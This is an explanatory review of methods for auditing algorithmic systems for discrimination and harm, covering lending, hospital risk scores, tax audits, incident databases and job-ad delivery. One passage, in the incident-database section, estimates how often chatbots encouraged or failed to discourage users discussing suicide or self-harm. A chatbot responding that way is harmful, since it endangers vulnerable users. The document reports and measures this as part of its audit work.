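Publicity is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They discussed their experiences on Yelp's own forum and took part in almost 700 lawsuits. The lawsuits failed, and nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this by filling in the form, and a researcher later did so in a formal audit. The case got little attention, perhaps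 because guests had less at stake and no forum for talking to each other. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

### Who decides what counts as a harm?

In the mortgage experiment, the researchers decided what the harm was. When people submit reports in their own words, they can also tell an auditor what they consider harmful. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. After release, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The team could easily have tested for this but hadn't thought to. Shen and colleagues argue that auditors who lack the relevant background may not recognise a harm even when they see it.

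Affected communities can also work out a shared view of what is wrong and what should change. In 2019 a group of YouTube creators tested whether the site was removing advertising from LGBTQ+ videos. They checked each other's findings and discussed what YouTube should do. Shen and colleagues call such a group a *counterpublic*, a term from political theory for a space where marginalised people form opinions outside the dominant public debate.

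Dai and colleagues (2026) make a democratic argument for giving users this role. Projects that seek public input on AI usually do so while a system is under development. But citizens' consent to a government is ongoing, and they think people should likewise be able to object to an AI system after its release and have those objections affect what happens next.

This is a good reason to listen to users, but it leaves open what to do when they disagree. Earlier studies that the paper cites found real disagreement among users, and participants in one were unsure whether some behaviour was harmful without knowing how others had experienced it. Pooling reports would help with that uncertainty, but the most common complaint isn't necessarily the most serious. A small religious minority could never generate as many reports as a large group annoyed by a change of tone. The published cases are much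 better evidence that users find problems than that pooled reports can settle disputes about values.

### Incident lists and the missing denominator

The best-known AI incident databases mostly collect news stories, and they cover any AI system. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news reports. It held 9,218 incidents at the time, plus 5,312 "hazards" that might have led to one.

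These lists are useful for learning what can go wrong. Their totals are hard to interpret because they combine three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

A rising total of incidents in a news-based list might mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. Dai and colleagues' method requires data on the makeup of a system's users, but a news-based list has no such population for comparison. Such lists are also more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They will probably miss a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English.

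Knowing the total number of conversations can change how we interpret the number of harmful ones. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
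| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The database alone showed a sixfold increase in harmful responses, but the number of conversations grew faster, so the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half.

The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The improvement comes from OpenAI's own assessment of its models' replies in "challenging" conversations, so the percentages may well be too high for typical ones. The figures also describe only the replies and don't show what happened to the people who received them. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation gave a 59% chance that use had risen while the risk per conversation had fallen, and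 a 32% chance that the trend was too uncertain to classify.

### Reporting duties and complaint channels

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but mainly from companies. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California had AI-specific reporting duties, with New York's to follow in 2027.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and lending. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists what qualifies: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Once the rules for such systems apply, a provider will have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days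 for a death and fifteen days for other cases. The clause on fundamental rights could cover discrimination, but only if the provider recognises the discrimination. The Act doesn't require the authorities to publish these reports or to combine them with reports on general-purpose models.

California's law, SB 53, is narrower. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Under either law, a hiring tool's rejection of every older applicant would not count as a critical safety incident.

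Companies can't report harms they don't notice, and some harms are so thinly spread that only reports from the people affected can reveal them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), an expert group commissioned by California's governor, recommend adverse-event reporting to track harm after release. They say existing regulators might be able to act on much of what it reveals.

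Affected people can complain to some regulators themselves. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act complain to a national authority, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations. Americans can complain about a lender to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or about a hiring tool to New York City's consumer and worker protection department. The state comptroller criticised how the city department handled such complaints. President Biden ordered the federal health department to set up a central record of harmful AI incidents, including discrimination, but his successor revoked the order.

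An authority that receives complaints would still need to know who uses the system before it could tell whether any group is overrepresented among the complainants. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, which could supply that information. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how providers should analyse the data.

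## What if the outcome that matters cannot be observed?

Even an auditor who knows exactly who uses a system may be unable to tell whether its refusals were mistakes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have turned up for court. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where the outcome is observed only for people who received one of the possible decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) points out that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that it is supposed to improve.

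The impact ratio avoids this problem because it compares only decisions. The problem arises when an auditor asks whether a lender turns away creditworthy people, and whether it does so more often in one group than another.

### The people a lender refused

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600 of them, and 540 repay. Let *k* be the number of the 400 refused applicants who would also have repaid. The share of creditworthy people whom the lender refused is then

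*k* / (540 + *k*)

The records show only that *k* is between 0 and 400, so the lender may have refused anywhere from none of the creditworthy people to 400 out of 940, or about 43%.

Even a sample of a million applicants, with the same proportions, would leave the range at 0 to 43%, because no one observes whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Two groups could have the same approval rate, and the same repayment rate among approved applicants, while the lender refused 43% of the creditworthy people in one group and none in the other.

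A cautious assumption is that the refused applicants were no more likely to repay than the approved ones, 90% of whom repaid. Under that assumption, *k* is at most 360, which lowers the upper limit only to 40%.

To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume more. Suppose the records also show who has a steady job. The auditor assumes that, among people with the same job status, the lender's decisions were unrelated to who would repay. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. Under this assumption, the refused applicants in each row below would have repaid at the same rate as the approved applicants in that row.

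| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Refused | Refused who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 600 | 500 | 460 (92%) | 100 | 92 |
| No steady job | 400 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 300 | 240 |

This makes *k* 332, so the lender refused about 38% of the creditworthy applicants.

The estimate is wrong if the lender knew something that the records leave out. A loan officer may have refused people who mentioned that their employer was about to close. Judges also see how defendants behave in court, which no dataset records. The estimate also requires the lender to have approved at least some applicants of every type, a condition called *overlap*. If the lender refused everyone with a recent bankruptcy, nobody knows whether such people would have repaid.

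*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming both conditions. When decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, it gives only a range, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) think overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption, because the people whom experts find easiest to refuse never appear among the known outcomes, so a model trained on everyone else can only extrapolate to them.

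### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender gives loans to 100 of the 400 and 70 repay, the best estimate of *k* is 280, which means the lender refused about 34% of creditworthy applicants. Allowing for chance, the share could be roughly 31% to 37%. The missing-at-random estimate of 38% would have been too high, presumably because the loan officers knew something that wasn't in the records.

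This remedy requires no assumption about why the lender refused people, but the lender must choose among them at random and offer those chosen the same loan terms as everyone else. The lender also has to accept 30 defaults. Releasing defendants at random would be harder to justify.

Some organisations have a natural version of this experiment because some of their decision-makers are stricter than others. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each officer. A strict officer approves 600, of whom 540 repay, and a lenient officer approves 800, of whom 690 repay. Apart from chance, the two pools contain the same number of creditworthy people. That number is at least 690, and at most 890 if everyone the lenient officer refused would have repaid. The strict officer therefore refused between 22% and 39% of the creditworthy applicants in their pool.

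*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces a method called *contraction*, which uses such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers. The auditor starts with the lenient officer's 800 approvals, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 the model rates riskiest. If 560 of the remaining 600 repay, the model has done better than the strict officer, who approved the same number of people and got 540 repayments.

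Contraction can't assess a model that would approve more people than the most lenient officer does. The method also depends on assigning applicants to officers at random. If the lenient officer handles the branch in the richest part of town, the comparison measures the neighbourhood as well as the officer. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines the assumptions needed to get an exact answer from differences between decision-makers, and calls them "overly strong".

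Automation can remove these differences. If a single model with a fixed cut-off makes every decision, an auditor has no lenient decision-maker to compare it with. The uniformity that Kim and Eisler think helps plaintiffs therefore also makes the system's mistakes harder to measure. An auditor could still compare companies that use the same model with different cut-offs, if similar people apply to each.

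De-Arteaga and her co-authors instead use consistent agreement between experts to fill in the missing data for training a model. This could be sensible for training, but it is risky for an audit. If every officer refuses the same group out of prejudice, the filled-in data will make those refusals look correct.

### Paying for the missing outcomes

*Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) works out how to obtain the missing outcomes at the lowest cost. The auditor can override a refusal and see whether the applicant repays the loan. Examining a refused applicant costs a small amount, and a loan that ends in default costs much more.

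The auditor wants to know how often the lender approves creditworthy people in each group, and how often it approves people who won't repay. For creditworthy people, the rate is

P(approved | would repay) = P(approved and repays) / P(would repay)

The lender can calculate the numerator, 54% in the example, from its existing records. It needs to make new loans only to find the denominator, which is somewhere between 54% and 94%.

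Das and colleagues' algorithm, RS-Audit, costs less than the obvious method of overriding every refusal until there are enough outcomes, because the auditor studies one group at a time and pays for nobody outside it. The audit stops once a set number of people with each outcome have been observed. Das and colleagues prove that no other method can cost much less in every case unless the auditor makes assumptions about the data. The number of outcomes the auditor has to buy depends on how often the lender refuses people in each group, how rare each outcome is and how precise the answer must be. It doesn't depend on the model's size, so this test is also complexity-agnostic, though it costs much more than comparing selection rates.

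The stopping rule behind their formal guarantee requires about 1.3 million people with each outcome in each group, assuming two groups, a margin of five percentage points and a one in twenty chance of error. In some experiments they capped the number per outcome and group at 1,000, because the code would otherwise have taken too long to run, and still got good estimates.

A second algorithm needs far fewer defaults, but it assumes that the characteristics of borrowers who repay and borrowers who default each follow a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and that the two distributions are far enough apart. The auditor can then guess most people's outcomes from their characteristics.

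Das and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated data and on standard datasets about incomes and law-school admissions. Auditing cost around 50% less than with the obvious alternatives. These datasets already contained everyone's outcome, so the researchers could hide some and reveal them on request. A real auditor would have to persuade a bank to make loans it expects to lose money on. The method also doesn't account for the time spent waiting for outcomes, although a loan can take years to repay.

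These remedies all assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. Kim's objection to hiring low-scoring candidates at random, that biased supervisors might still give them bad reviews, applies here too. An experiment that reveals previously unseen outcomes can't correct errors in how people measure them.

### Cost in place of illness

An accurate measurement can also be of the wrong thing. American hospitals run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

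*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such tool at a large academic hospital. The data included scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward for its programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

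The tool did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

This happened because the tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

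An auditor who had checked the scores against later costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The tool was predicting costs, as its developers had trained it to do, and a larger model that predicted them more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many people this affected by simulating a programme without the health gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

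They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
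| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to health nearly doubled the Black share. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say that changing the target raised the share to 46.5%, but that figure comes from the simulated swap. The new model's 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital might achieve by retraining.

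Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

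The researchers found the disparity by comparing the model's scores with health records that existed independently of it, so they did not need to examine its weights or code. To explain the disparity, they also had to know the training target, and they had the model's inputs. They say that auditors without this kind of information can usually only guess at the mechanism. The study is therefore good evidence that an outcome audit can find harm without anyone examining the model's internals, provided a better measure of the outcome exists and the auditor can obtain it.

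The measure of health was also imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If such illnesses were more common among Black patients, the true gap was larger than the measured one. Laboratory tests are less subjective than diagnoses, but a patient still has to see someone to get tested.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit which begins after an organisation has chosen a system's objective can certify an unfair policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. They think these questions would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. That seems too optimistic, because cost was the standard target across the industry. A Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used tools judged their accuracy by how well they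 predicted it. A developer could easily have documented the choice and defended it as normal practice. The comparison with patients' health is what made the problem hard to dismiss.

### Arrests in place of crime

When the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters, researchers call the error *label bias*. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their data usually show whom the police arrested or charged.

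Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence within two years. The police arrest half the offenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky. An auditor who compares its scores with arrests will find them accurate for both neighbourhoods.

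Giving the model more information can make this worse. Without addresses, the model would give everyone in the example the same risk, 7.5%, which is too low. Adding addresses improves its predictions of arrests but introduces a difference in risk that doesn't exist. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) challenges the widespread view that a model with more data will predict at least as well as one with less.

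Arrest records alone can't show whether a gap in arrests comes from differences in offending or in policing. An auditor needs other evidence, such as surveys of victims, and even those don't identify most offenders. This makes criminal justice harder to audit than the hospital programme, where the better measure was already in the patients' files. Obermeyer and colleagues mention a similar problem in lending, where credit models learn from outcomes tied to income, which reflects disparities in employment and pay.

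### Incomplete and anonymised records

Even if the right outcome has been recorded for everyone, the auditor has to obtain the data, and a company may share only part of it or alter it to protect people's privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how partial or altered data affects an audit.

The study used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. The researchers trained one model to predict reoffending in the Georgia data and another to predict public health insurance coverage in the New York data. They measured each model's racial disparities with complete audit data, then repeated the audit with worse data and compared the results. Because the original models had fairly small disparities, the researchers also created versions with large ones by reassigning most of the people with positive predictions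 to the disadvantaged group.

An auditor can calculate the usual measures of disparity from only the number of correct and incorrect predictions in each group. A company can also use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to those totals to limit what anyone can learn about a single person. With more than 5,000 people in the data, the results remained reliable even with strong privacy protection. With 1,000 people, the company had to add about a tenth as much noise to keep them reliable.

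In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals to examine the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. The institute couldn't query the model or see its inputs, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

Totals allow only the comparisons that someone planned for. An auditor who has only totals for each race can't look for a mistreated subgroup within a race, and totals pooled across jobs can hide disparities in particular jobs, as they did at pymetrics.

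Individual records allow more kinds of analysis, but the audits based on them went wrong more easily:

- With small samples, the auditor could blame the wrong group. When the true gap in predicted reoffending was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction. With 500 people, a quarter did.
- Missing inputs mattered if the auditor had to run the model on the incomplete records. Where the disparity was large, removing an important input made it look smaller. If the company supplied the model's original predictions, removing inputs afterwards did no harm to the measurement.
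- Gaps in one group's records could create a disparity or partly hide one. When the researchers deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, a fair model looked biased and a very biased model looked slightly less so. Deleting just 1% of the values for the five most important inputs moved many estimates outside the normal range, though often not far enough to change the conclusion.

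Synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones, did worst. Companies and consultants promote it as a way to share data safely. Of the four generators Zaccour and colleagues tried, PrivBayes made every model look fair, including the versions with large disparities. The other three preserved some of the disparity but still understated it, so an auditor using such data could clear a discriminatory system in good faith.

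The researchers also tested audits in which the auditor cannot access the model or its predictions and trains a copy instead. This worked if the auditor had enough complete data and knew the model's type and settings, which a company that refuses access is unlikely to reveal.

These simulations changed one thing at a time, but a real dataset may have several of the problems at once. The simulated auditor also knew everyone's race and outcome. The parole data contain another selective-labels problem, because people whom Georgia did not release could not reoffend in the community. For the main results on reoffending, Zaccour and colleagues chose a measure that does not use the recorded outcomes, because of racial bias in rearrests.

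An auditor can count the people and blank values in a dataset, but can't easily tell that an input is missing altogether if the company hasn't said what the model uses. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) partly solves this by training two simple models on the auditor's data, one to imitate the system's scores and one to predict the actual outcomes. If the system used a useful input that the auditor's data lacks, both models will tend to make their biggest errors on the same people.

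Tan and colleagues' test suggested that ProPublica's data on COMPAS probably lacked at least one important input. They also tried the imitation on Chicago police data containing 16 characteristics. The police said their risk score used only eight of these, and the imitation model gave weight to only those eight. But the model that predicts outcomes is trained on recorded outcomes, and Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have biased those too.

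### Harms with no agreed measure

People largely agree on what they would measure about loans, illness and crime if they could, but they agree less about whether a chatbot's reply is demeaning.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 replies to users in each of two groups and asks three people to review each reply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer calls the reply demeaning | 90 (9%) | 60 (6%) |
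| At least two reviewers call it demeaning | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |

The system treats group A worse if one reviewer's objection is enough, but group B worse if a majority has to object. The auditor could collect a million replies and measure both rates almost perfectly without learning which one to use. The choice of reviewers also affects the result.

A factual question, such as whether a reply mentions someone's weight, is a poor substitute for the disputed judgement, because a doctor's advice and a playground insult can both mention weight. Reviewers would probably agree more often on the factual question, but their answers wouldn't distinguish the two. *Judging facts, judging norms* finds that, in systems that judge people's behaviour, asking reviewers about facts instead of whether someone broke a rule changes the resulting automated judgements. It also criticises the assumption that a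 system that predicts the facts is automatically suitable for helping people make the judgement.

Lost autonomy is harder still to detect, because there may be no event to review. Suppose someone accepts 90% of an assistant's suggestions about what to read, buy and say to their friends. That rate could mean that the suggestions are excellent or that the person has stopped thinking about the choices. A satisfaction survey may not help, and the person is unlikely to report a harm, because someone who has come to rely on the assistant may be happy with it.

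An auditor could take the assistant away from some users at random and compare their later choices with those of users who kept it. This would show whether the assistant changed people's choices, but not whether the change was for the worse, because good advice also changes choices. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that health care cost was a bad proxy for illness because they had a better measure of illness to compare it with, but nobody has a similar measure of how freely a person made a decision.

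## What if the victims cannot be identified?

Even if everyone agrees on which outcomes are harmful, an auditor may not know who suffered them. The records may omit people's race, so nobody can compare racial groups. People may not know that a system made a decision about them. Or the system may slightly raise everyone's risk of a harm that is already common, so nobody can tell which cases it caused.

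### Inferring race from names and addresses

American mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, but the law restricts collecting it for credit cards and car loans. Regulators checking those loans for racial discrimination have therefore inferred race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian improved surname geocoding (BISG).

The method uses census data on the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods. With two groups, it is easiest to express in odds, where the odds of being Black are the probability of being Black divided by the probability of not being Black:

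odds given name and address = (odds given name × odds given address) / odds in the whole population

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, as are 50% of people in a certain neighbourhood and 12% of the national population. The corresponding odds of being Black are 0.67, 1 and 0.136. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives odds of about 4.9, or a probability of 83%, for someone with that surname in that neighbourhood. This is higher than either 40% or 50% because both are far above the national share. This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

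An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. *Thresholding* assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50%. *Weighting* counts each person partly in each group, so the person described above counts as 0.83 of a Black applicant and 0.17 of a non-Black one.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how both methods can go wrong. In its example, a rich neighbourhood contains 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only addresses and uses a 50% cut-off will assign everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged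 group and everyone else to the disadvantaged group, and measure a gap of 100 points.

The table shows the results of both methods for this lender and two others. The second lender, also from Chen and colleagues, approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The third lender is invented and favours the advantaged group in both neighbourhoods, approving 80% of the advantaged group and 60% of the disadvantaged group in the rich one, and 40% and 20% in the poor one. All gaps are in percentage points.

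| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting | Gaps consistent with the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Favours the advantaged group within each neighbourhood | 36 | 48 | 19 | −12 to 92 |

Thresholding exaggerates the gap because it counts loans to disadvantaged people in the rich neighbourhood as loans to the advantaged group. Weighting assumes that the lender treats neighbours alike, so it misses any difference in how they are treated. It misses almost half the gap in the last row, where the lender treats neighbours differently by race, which is what an auditor would want to find.

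Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race. When they estimated race from location alone, thresholding overstated the racial gaps and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. Regulators had used BISG to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, which was controversial partly because other research suggested that BISG exaggerates disparities.

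*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) calculates a range instead of a single figure. It combines a dataset that records decisions with another that records race, linked only by proxies such as address, and works out every gap between groups that is consistent with both. The last column of the table shows this kind of range. The third lender approves 74 people in the rich neighbourhood. Only 30 people there are disadvantaged, so at least 44 of the loans must have gone to advantaged people, and as many as 70 could have. Repeating this for the poor neighbourhood puts the overall gap anywhere from −12 to 92 points, so the auditor can't tell which group did better.

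Better proxies could narrow this range, but more applicants would not. Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications and could not rule out a gap of zero. They got a clearer answer about a formula for prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because some genes that affect the right dose also correlate with race. Among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear.

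### Racial disparities in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race either. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) inferred race from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. It used data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected about 780,000 for an ordinary (non-research) audit.

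The ranges that Kallus and colleagues propose were too wide to show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. Elzayn and colleagues instead used two estimates that should err in opposite directions. One is based on weighting. The other comes from fitting a straight line that relates the audit rate to the inferred probability of being Black, then calculating the difference in the audit rate between a probability of 0% and one of 100%.

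Write *D* for the true gap and *b* for a taxpayer's inferred probability of being Black. Let *Y* be 1 if the IRS audits the taxpayer and 0 otherwise, and let *B* be 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise. With enough data,

weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

straight-line estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same inferred probability, Black taxpayers are more likely to face an audit. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher inferred probability are more likely to face an audit, which could happen because their names and neighbourhoods are also associated with lower incomes. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

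The researchers checked this by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where voters can state their race. Both covariances were positive, and voter records from six other states gave similar results. Having some records of people's actual race made the inference much more convincing.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*.

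Black taxpayers claim this credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates in the main analysis. Among claimants alone, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was still 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others. The size of their errors did not explain the gap either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

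The IRS usually discovers underreporting only when it audits someone, which makes errors hard to examine. This is the problem of selective labels. To avoid it, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 returns that the IRS had chosen at random for research audits, and simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit. The simulated system selected Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants when the aim was to find people who had claimed too much in credits, but at a lower rate when the aim was to find the most unpaid tax of any kind.

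The IRS's main programme for auditing claimants looks for excessive credits. But the claimants who owe the most tend to hide business income, and they are less likely than other claimants to be Black. As with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness, much of the disparity came from the choice of target. Looking for unpaid tax instead would find more of it, but each audit would cost more. Elzayn and colleagues could measure the disparity without knowing how the IRS chose returns, but they needed detailed tax data and some knowledge of the selection process to explain it.

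### How the IRS responded

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told a Senate committee chairman that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He added that the agency would use inferred race only to study past decisions, never to choose whom to audit.

That September he wrote that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. The IRS (2023) planned to substantially reduce the number of audits by mail focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. A committee advising the Treasury Department (2024) reported another cause: the IRS was more likely to lack data on Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents claiming children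 for the credit.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2025), found that the IRS had greatly reduced EITC audits but had no results yet on the disparity and no measurable goals for reducing it. The choice of goal matters because if the IRS halved the number of audits in every group, the gap in percentage points would halve, but Black taxpayers would still be audited at the same multiple of everyone else's rate. The agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, after large job cuts, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. A smaller gap in percentage points since then might therefore be weak evidence that selection has become fairer.

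### Advertisements that people never see

Unlike someone facing a tax audit, who gets a letter, someone who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know there is anything to complain about and doesn't appear in the employer's records.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women are qualified for a job, and a website shows the advertisement to 5,000 of the men and 1,000 of the women. One in ten of those who see it apply, and the employer interviews a fifth of the applicants from each group, or 100 men and 20 women. An auditor who starts with the applicants will calculate an impact ratio of 1, but among all the qualified people the ratio is 0.2. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, summarises research by Vecchione, Barocas and Levy that criticises audits because they often study a single moment that is easy to count, such as whether an employer replies to a CV, and miss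 who saw the advertisement.

An auditor can find such disparities by buying advertisements. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for various kinds of job, all with the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber-industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The researchers had not asked for these differences, so the differences must have come from how Facebook delivered the advertisements.

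Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build target audiences in which the white voters lived in some regions and the Black voters in others. They could then estimate from the regional figures how many people of each race had seen the advertisement. They repeated the test with the regions swapped, in case the region itself made a difference.

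In another experiment, they made images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Advertisements with stereotypically male images still reached a different audience from those with stereotypically female images. This suggests that Facebook's software was responding to the images before users could react to them.

A difference between audiences isn't always discrimination, since one group may be more likely to have the qualifications a job requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounted for this by comparing ads for pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of men and women in the existing workforce, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. On Facebook, the ads' audiences reflected the gender makeup of the existing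 workforces, a skew that qualifications couldn't explain. The audit found no such pattern on LinkedIn.

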